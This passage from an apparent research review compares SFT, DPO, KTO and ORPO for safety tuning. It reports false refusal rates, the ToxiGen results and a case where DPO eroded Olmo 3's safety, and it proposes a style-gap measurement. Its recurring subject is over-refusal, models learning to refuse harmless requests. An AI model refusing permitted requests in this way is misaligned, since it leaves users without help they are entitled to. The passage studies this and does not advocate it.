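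The training data explain most of this. The harmless prompts had only one answer each, so Lim and colleagues could not use them for DPO. Every DPO pair combined a harmful prompt with a chosen refusal and a rejected answer from the original model, so refusing more often always lowered the loss. When they restricted KTO to the same harmful prompts, its false refusal rate rose from 1.0% to 30.6%, higher than DPO's. A developer could correct the imbalance by adding pairs in which a helpful answer to a harmless prompt is preferred to a refusal.

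Some of the benefit carried over from Singlish to ToxiGen, a test built from machine-written statements about minority groups. Toxic replies fell from 19.5% before training to 9.8% after SFT alone and 5.5% after SFT and DPO. But Lim and colleagues did not report false refusals on that test, and a model that refuses too much will also write fewer toxic replies.

### A change of topic

Karouzos and colleagues, whose summarisation tests showed DPO fitting a model to its training register, also tested safety on prompts about cybercrime (the source category) and about violence and physical harm (the target category). They measured the percentage of replies that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe.

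In one run, Karouzos and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with SFT on a larger model's answers to the violence prompts. It scored 99.78% on cybercrime and 95.64% on violence. DPO on pairs built from the same answers then lowered these scores to 74.52% and 63.14%. KTO and ORPO kept both scores above 95%, and so did DPO when the base model was Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that DPO can overwrite safety learned in SFT, depending on the model.

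DPO did not always make Olmo 3 less safe. After SFT on ordinary data from both categories, the model scored in the low forties on cybercrime, and DPO on cybercrime pairs raised its score to 82.72%.

The drop shows that a model can lose safe behaviour during DPO even on the topic of its preference pairs. It is not evidence of lost style invariance, because the prompts in this test changed in topic, not style. The moderation tool checks only whether a reply is unsafe, so the test can't detect false refusals.

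### Lost invariance or worse wording

These studies do not show that DPO makes refusals depend more on style. That would require giving a model the same requests in two styles, before and after DPO, and none of the studies reports doing this. The Hausa and Singlish tests each use a single variety, with no matching prompts in standard English.

In Hausa, moving from SFT to DPO improved the model's decisions about when to refuse but worsened its wording. The untuned model already decided about as well, so the whole process did little to improve those decisions. In Singlish, the decisions got worse. The firmest conclusion is that models learn to refuse too much when their safety pairs contain no harmless requests. The KTO result suggests that changing the objective would not solve this.

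Researchers could write the same harmful and harmless requests in standard English and in another variety, then score the model in each variety by the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. The style gap is the difference between the two scores, and researchers could measure how much DPO changes it. Fluent speakers should rate the wording of the refusals separately, so that clumsy language does not count as a wrong decision.
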